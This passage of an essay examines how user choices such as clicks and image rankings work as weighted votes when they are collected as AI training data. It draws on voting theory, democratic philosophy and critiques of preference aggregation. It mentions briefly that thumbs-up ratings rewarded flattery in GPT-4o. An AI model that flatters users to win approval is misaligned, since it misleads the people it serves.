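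In a large electorate, the side with the larger total benefit almost certainly wins, even if the burden of voting is not uniformly distributed across people. The chance of casting a decisive vote is so small that only people with a burden close to zero take part, and burdens within that narrow range are distributed almost uniformly. As the electorate grows, the share of people who vote falls but the number of voters rises, so luck has less effect on the result.

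For example, if 60 percent of people gain 1 from A and 40 percent gain 3 from B, B wins a large election with about 61 percent of the votes. Even a tenth of the population can defeat the rest if its members care more than nine times as much.

The proof assumes that there are two options, that nobody votes more than once, and that people correctly judge their chance of affecting the result. It also assumes that voting costs range down to zero and are unrelated to preferences. In the published version, Krishna and Morgan (2015) allow more uncertainty about the size of the electorate, but show that the side with the smaller total benefit can win if certain conditions on values, costs and electorate sizes don't hold. The result also applies only to simple majorities. If A needs two thirds of the votes, it wins only if its supporters' total benefit is more than four times the other side's.

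### Why clicks differ from votes

People seldom click to influence a future model. A Midjourney user upscales a picture because they want the picture, so their activity shows how much they get out of the product now. This is some evidence of their stake in the next version, which they will probably use too, but not of how much that version matters to anyone else.

The burden of clicking also depends on free time, language and access. In Krishna and Morgan's formula, halving a group's burden has the same effect as doubling its stakes. Suppose that out of every 100 people, 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B, and everyone gains equally from getting their favourite. If B's supporters have half the burden because the interface is in their language, they count as 80 people against A's 60, and B wins. The clicks would look the same if both groups had the same burden and B's supporters cared twice as much.

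Some barriers to taking part remain significant, since a person may need a subscription, a suitable device or a second language before making a first choice. Eguia and Xefteris point out in *Implementation by vote-buying mechanisms* that if everyone in a large society faces the same fixed cost of taking part, only the people most willing to pay will take part.

Rewards can also make people active when they have little at stake. Midjourney's prize of free computing time gives people a reason to rank images even if they don't care what the next model draws. However, *Is Mandatory Voting Better than Voluntary Voting?* (Krasa and Polborn, 2005) shows that too few people usually vote in large electorates, and that a subsidy for voters can correct this. Midjourney's prize, by contrast, mainly encourages those who already have the most weight.

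#### When people can vote as often as they like

Krishna and Morgan's voters have one vote each, whereas a curator can click all day. Eguia and Xefteris analyse a contest between two options in which people can do as much as they like for their side, at a rising cost. The result depends on κ, the percentage by which a person's total cost rises when they do 1 percent more, measured at very low levels of activity. In a large society, a person's activity is proportional to

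(willingness to pay)^(1/(κ − 1)),

where willingness to pay is how much they would give up to make their side more likely to win.

| κ | Activity of someone who is willing to pay twice as much as another person |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 times as high |
| 2 | 2 times as high |
| 1.5 | 4 times as high |
| 1.1 | About 1,000 times as high |

When κ is 2, the side with the greater total willingness to pay wins. Higher values bring the result closer to a headcount, and values close to 1 bring it closer to what the keenest person wants. If every click takes the same few seconds, κ is 1, just outside the range the theorem covers. Small differences in enthusiasm could then produce enormous differences in activity, which may partly explain why so few people supply so many ratings.

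A developer could correct for this by counting a person who makes n choices as √n people. A weight of 10 would then take 100 clicks and a weight of 20 would take 400, so κ would be 2. But the theorem would apply only if people clicked to influence the model. The correction would also reward anyone who spread their clicks over many accounts, since 100 accounts with one click each would count ten times as much as one account with 100 clicks.

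If people could buy each other's votes, the outcome would be still more lopsided. Casella and Turban (2014), in *Democracy Undone*, find that only the person on each side who cares most would try to buy votes, and that each would try to buy enough to control a majority.

Willingness to pay is also a poor measure of need, because it rises with wealth. Eguia and Xefteris calculate that, with κ at 2 and under a common assumption about the value of money, an American household with an income of $142,000 would have about five times the influence of one with $28,000, even if both cared equally. Free time has a similar effect online, where a student with five spare hours can easily outvote a parent with one.

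### Experience and openness

Heavy users also know the outputs better. Someone who has looked at thousands of generated pictures may notice a distorted hand or a stale composition that a newcomer would miss. A programmer who has used an assistant for a year may recognise suggestions that will cause trouble later.

This is a good reason to give weight to knowledge, but activity is a poor measure of it. Most of gwern's thousands of image rankings seemed to add little, but each could count as much as the first. Experts also get tired, and *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) cites evidence that radiologists may make up to 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. On questions of taste, it is also unclear why experience should give anyone a larger say over what other people see.

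Another advantage of open curation is that no authority has to pick the voters. A company that recruits annotators can favour people who agree with it, as OpenAI did when it screened InstructGPT's contractors. On an open site, people who dislike the results can join and start voting. The advantage matters most if the alternative is a company that chooses its annotators in secret. But open sites still involve selection, because prices, languages and interfaces determine who joins, and developers later decide which sites to collect data from.

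### Political equality and people who never click

Defenders of political equality can accept that some people care or know more than others and still insist on one vote each, because everyone's interests matter equally. Eguia and Xefteris describe a trade-off between this ideal and letting people express how strongly they feel. They also cite the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle that power in one sphere of life shouldn't carry over into another. This principle would count against turning wealth into votes and, it seems, free time into influence over a public technology.

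According to the all-affected principle, a person should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects their interests. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) links the principle to a basic intuition about democracy, that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.

A model can affect people who never use it. An illustrator may lose commissions to an image generator, and a community may have to live with how the generator usually portrays its members. If these people make no choices that reach training, their activity weight is zero, and reweighting can't change that.

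Philosophers disagree about how much weight each affected person should have. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) argue that a person's weight should be proportional to how much the decision affects them. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who votes yes, and very little to the other two, who vote no. All three proposals fail if votes count equally but pass if votes are weighted by stakes, so that each person decides the question that matters most to them.

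The all-affected principle doesn't rule out unequal weights, so a heavy user could appeal to it. But on Angell and Huseby's view, a person's weight depends on their stake, whether or not they are active, so the heavy user would have to show that the model matters more to them than to the illustrator.

Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power, to divide among all the decisions that affect them. A developer could approximate this within one dataset by weighting each of a person's n choices by 1/n. Angell and Huseby reply that "one person, one vote" is convincing mainly when people have roughly equal stakes.

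Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would also take into account how well off people are. Angell and Huseby reject this as a general rule for weighting votes, but they think autonomy matters more for people who have little of it. A billionaire's investment therefore needn't outweigh a poor community's interest in a site important to its way of life.

Lagerspetz argues in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that only Goodin's expansive reading of the principle is coherent. On that reading, anyone a decision might affect has a claim to take part. The principle then can't be used for its original purpose, setting the boundaries of an electorate, because almost everyone could claim a say in almost everything. This is a serious problem for a country that has to decide who may vote, but less serious for a developer, who can survey a random sample of a very large population, including people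 who don't use the product.

### Do choices show what people want?

All these arguments depend on choices revealing preferences worth adding up. They may not, since the smart pantry, for example, records only that its owner eats Doritos. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this an inversion problem, because the designer has to work backwards from behaviour to a mental state that nobody has measured.

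Inferring preferences from clicks has been compared to using sonar. A submarine's crew records how long sound takes to return, but needs the physics of sound in water to turn that time into a distance. Similarly, a developer needs a psychological theory to turn clicks into preferences. More clicks don't remove that need, since they only make the same behaviour easier to predict.

An audit of Facebook found that its ranking algorithm placed posts by friends of a different race lower in American users' feeds, and a second audit found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India. When researchers asked users which posts they wanted to see, the users seemed to value both groups' posts equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends didn't show this bias, and people choose friends more deliberately than they click on posts. In a related laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase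 the bias. Kleinberg and Mullainathan conclude that the ranking algorithm had learned from automatic reactions that its users wouldn't endorse.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that the most automatic behaviour is probably also the most common in the data. If so, counting every choice equally gives the most weight to the choices people thought about least, which weakens the case for weighting people by their activity.

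They suggest partial remedies. A developer can compare quick signals, such as clicks, with slower ones, such as reading an article to the end. It can also ask a small sample of people what they want on reflection, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and apply the result to a larger log. Search engines already allow for people's tendency to click on whatever is at the top of the page, and this improves results without a full theory of what users are thinking.

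Behaviour is sometimes a reliable guide to what people want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models people whose impulses conflict with their considered preferences, and finds that engagement reflects how much users benefit from some kinds of content but not others. Someone who upscales a picture for a birthday card probably wants that picture. Thumbs-up ratings for flattery, as with GPT-4o, are a much less reliable guide.

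A developer who overrides people's choices has to decide which ones are mistakes. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) write in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* that leaving choices alone respects people's differences but does little about their errors, while steering people towards better choices requires assumptions about what is good for everyone. They propose that algorithms act as thought partners and help people reach a view they would accept on reflection. Curation could then use those views, although collecting them would take far more effort than logging a click.

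#### The case against aggregating preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to using preferences as a target even when developers measure them well. People's answers about the same model depend on the question. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but judge it differently once they consider the law and the interests of writers. Preferences also adapt to what is available.

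Many AI researchers justify adding up preferences with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI system follow the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, that people share the same beliefs about the world, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities:

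U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

The theorem leaves the weights open, so weights based on activity satisfy it as well as equal ones. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that a person who didn't know whose life they would lead should give each life the same probability, and therefore the same weight. That person also wouldn't know how much time they would have for rating pictures, so the argument counts against activity weights unless activity reflects how much people benefit.

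Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that developers align each system with standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. In their interpretation of RLHF, an annotator who follows guidelines is judging whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than reporting a personal wish. Curators follow no such guidelines, so the argument is a stronger objection to curation than to RLHF.

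Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, agree that developers shouldn't aim to satisfy aggregated preferences, but they don't trust negotiation either, because if the parties hold harmful values, the outcome may reflect those values. They propose a minimum standard that no vote can override. A system should be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law, and should adapt to people's differing values only once it meets that standard. They argue that people say they want accurate and honest AI but reward answers that match their own views.

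This would help with flattery, but it can't determine whether pictures should be warm or cold. Someone also has to choose the floor, and Kazeev and Phan respond to the objection that their own choice reflects a particular culture. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a similar difficulty for reflective preferences. People have preferences at several levels, from immediate reactions to long-term commitments, and it isn't clear which should have authority.

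A defender of curation can reply that pictures have hardly any standard beyond what people like. If developers ignored users' choices, the taste of a company or a few experts would replace those choices. This reply is convincing for the colour of a sunset, but much less so for medical advice or the portrayal of a religious minority.

### What each counting rule treats as fair

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that every prediction policy advances some social preferences, so one can ask which measure of social welfare it maximises. The choice of measure matters in the A, B, C example, where Group 1 is 60 percent of the people, C is worth 4 to everyone, and both groups are equally active. The table treats the values as measures of benefit.

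| Result | Average value for group 1 | Average value for group 2 | Average over all people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All A (total utility, approval or majority) | 10 | 1 | 6.4 |
| 62% A, 38% B (Nash welfare) | 6.6 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Half A, half B (best for the worse-off group) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Someone who wants to maximize total utility accepts group 2's loss because group 1 gains more, which requires comparing benefits between people. Approval voting gives the same result here only because people keep outputs in proportion to their value. In general, approval voting can favor an output that many people tolerate over one that slightly fewer people love.

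Majority rule counts each person's ranking once, so it doesn't compare how much people benefit. It would still select A even if B were worth 1,000 to group 2. Some people see this as a flaw, while others see it as protection against people who exaggerate their feelings.

Nash welfare measures proportional gains, so raising one person's value from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another's from 5 to 10. A group that gets almost nothing therefore has a strong claim to improvement. But curation weights each group by how many keep-or-discard decisions it makes, so the bargain is fair per decision rather than per person, and a group that makes no decisions gets no weight.

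Under total utility, whether giving active people more weight leads to the right result depends on why they are more active. If group 2 decides three times as often, keep-or-discard ends with all B. If the values in the table are correct, the average benefit falls from 6.4 to 4.6. But if group 2 is more active because every output matters three times as much to it, the same clicks lead to a better result. B then gives an average benefit of 12.6 and A only 7.2, so the active minority should win.

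### Legitimacy without consent

Few curators have agreed to have their choices counted as votes. The volunteers behind Simulacra Aesthetic Captions knew what their ratings were for, but a Midjourney user who upscaled a picture had no reason to think of a model AMD would make later. People who don't know that a choice counts as a vote can't consider its wider effects or decide to abstain. They also have no reason to vote tactically, which makes their choices more sincere.

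The lack of a designer doesn't by itself make the result illegitimate. Nobody designed the vocabulary of English or consented to it, and people who write a lot have influenced it more than others, yet few would call it unjust. AI training differs because a developer decides to download a particular dataset and build a product from it. The developer can be asked to justify that decision even if the clicks in the dataset accumulated without a plan.

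Annotator pools don't have the public's consent either. Annotators agree to do a job, but the people who use the chatbot or are affected by it didn't agree to the choice of annotators or to their guidelines. *Against Coercion* (2026) adds that annotators are typically not experts in ethics, and that even experts don't agree on a single list of values. The lack of public consent is therefore a weak reason to prefer one system to the other. A stronger reason to prefer annotator pools is that critics know which company to hold to account.

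Asking everyone affected for their consent would be impossible. Contractualists instead judge rules by whether people would accept them in a fair negotiation, or whether anyone could reasonably reject them. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems use less resource-intensive approximations to such agreements when time and computing power are limited.

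By this test, the illustrator could reasonably reject a rule that gives no weight to anyone who doesn't click. A heavy user would find it harder to reject a cap that still gave them more say than most people. It would also be hard to justify keeping the rule secret from the people whose choices it counts.
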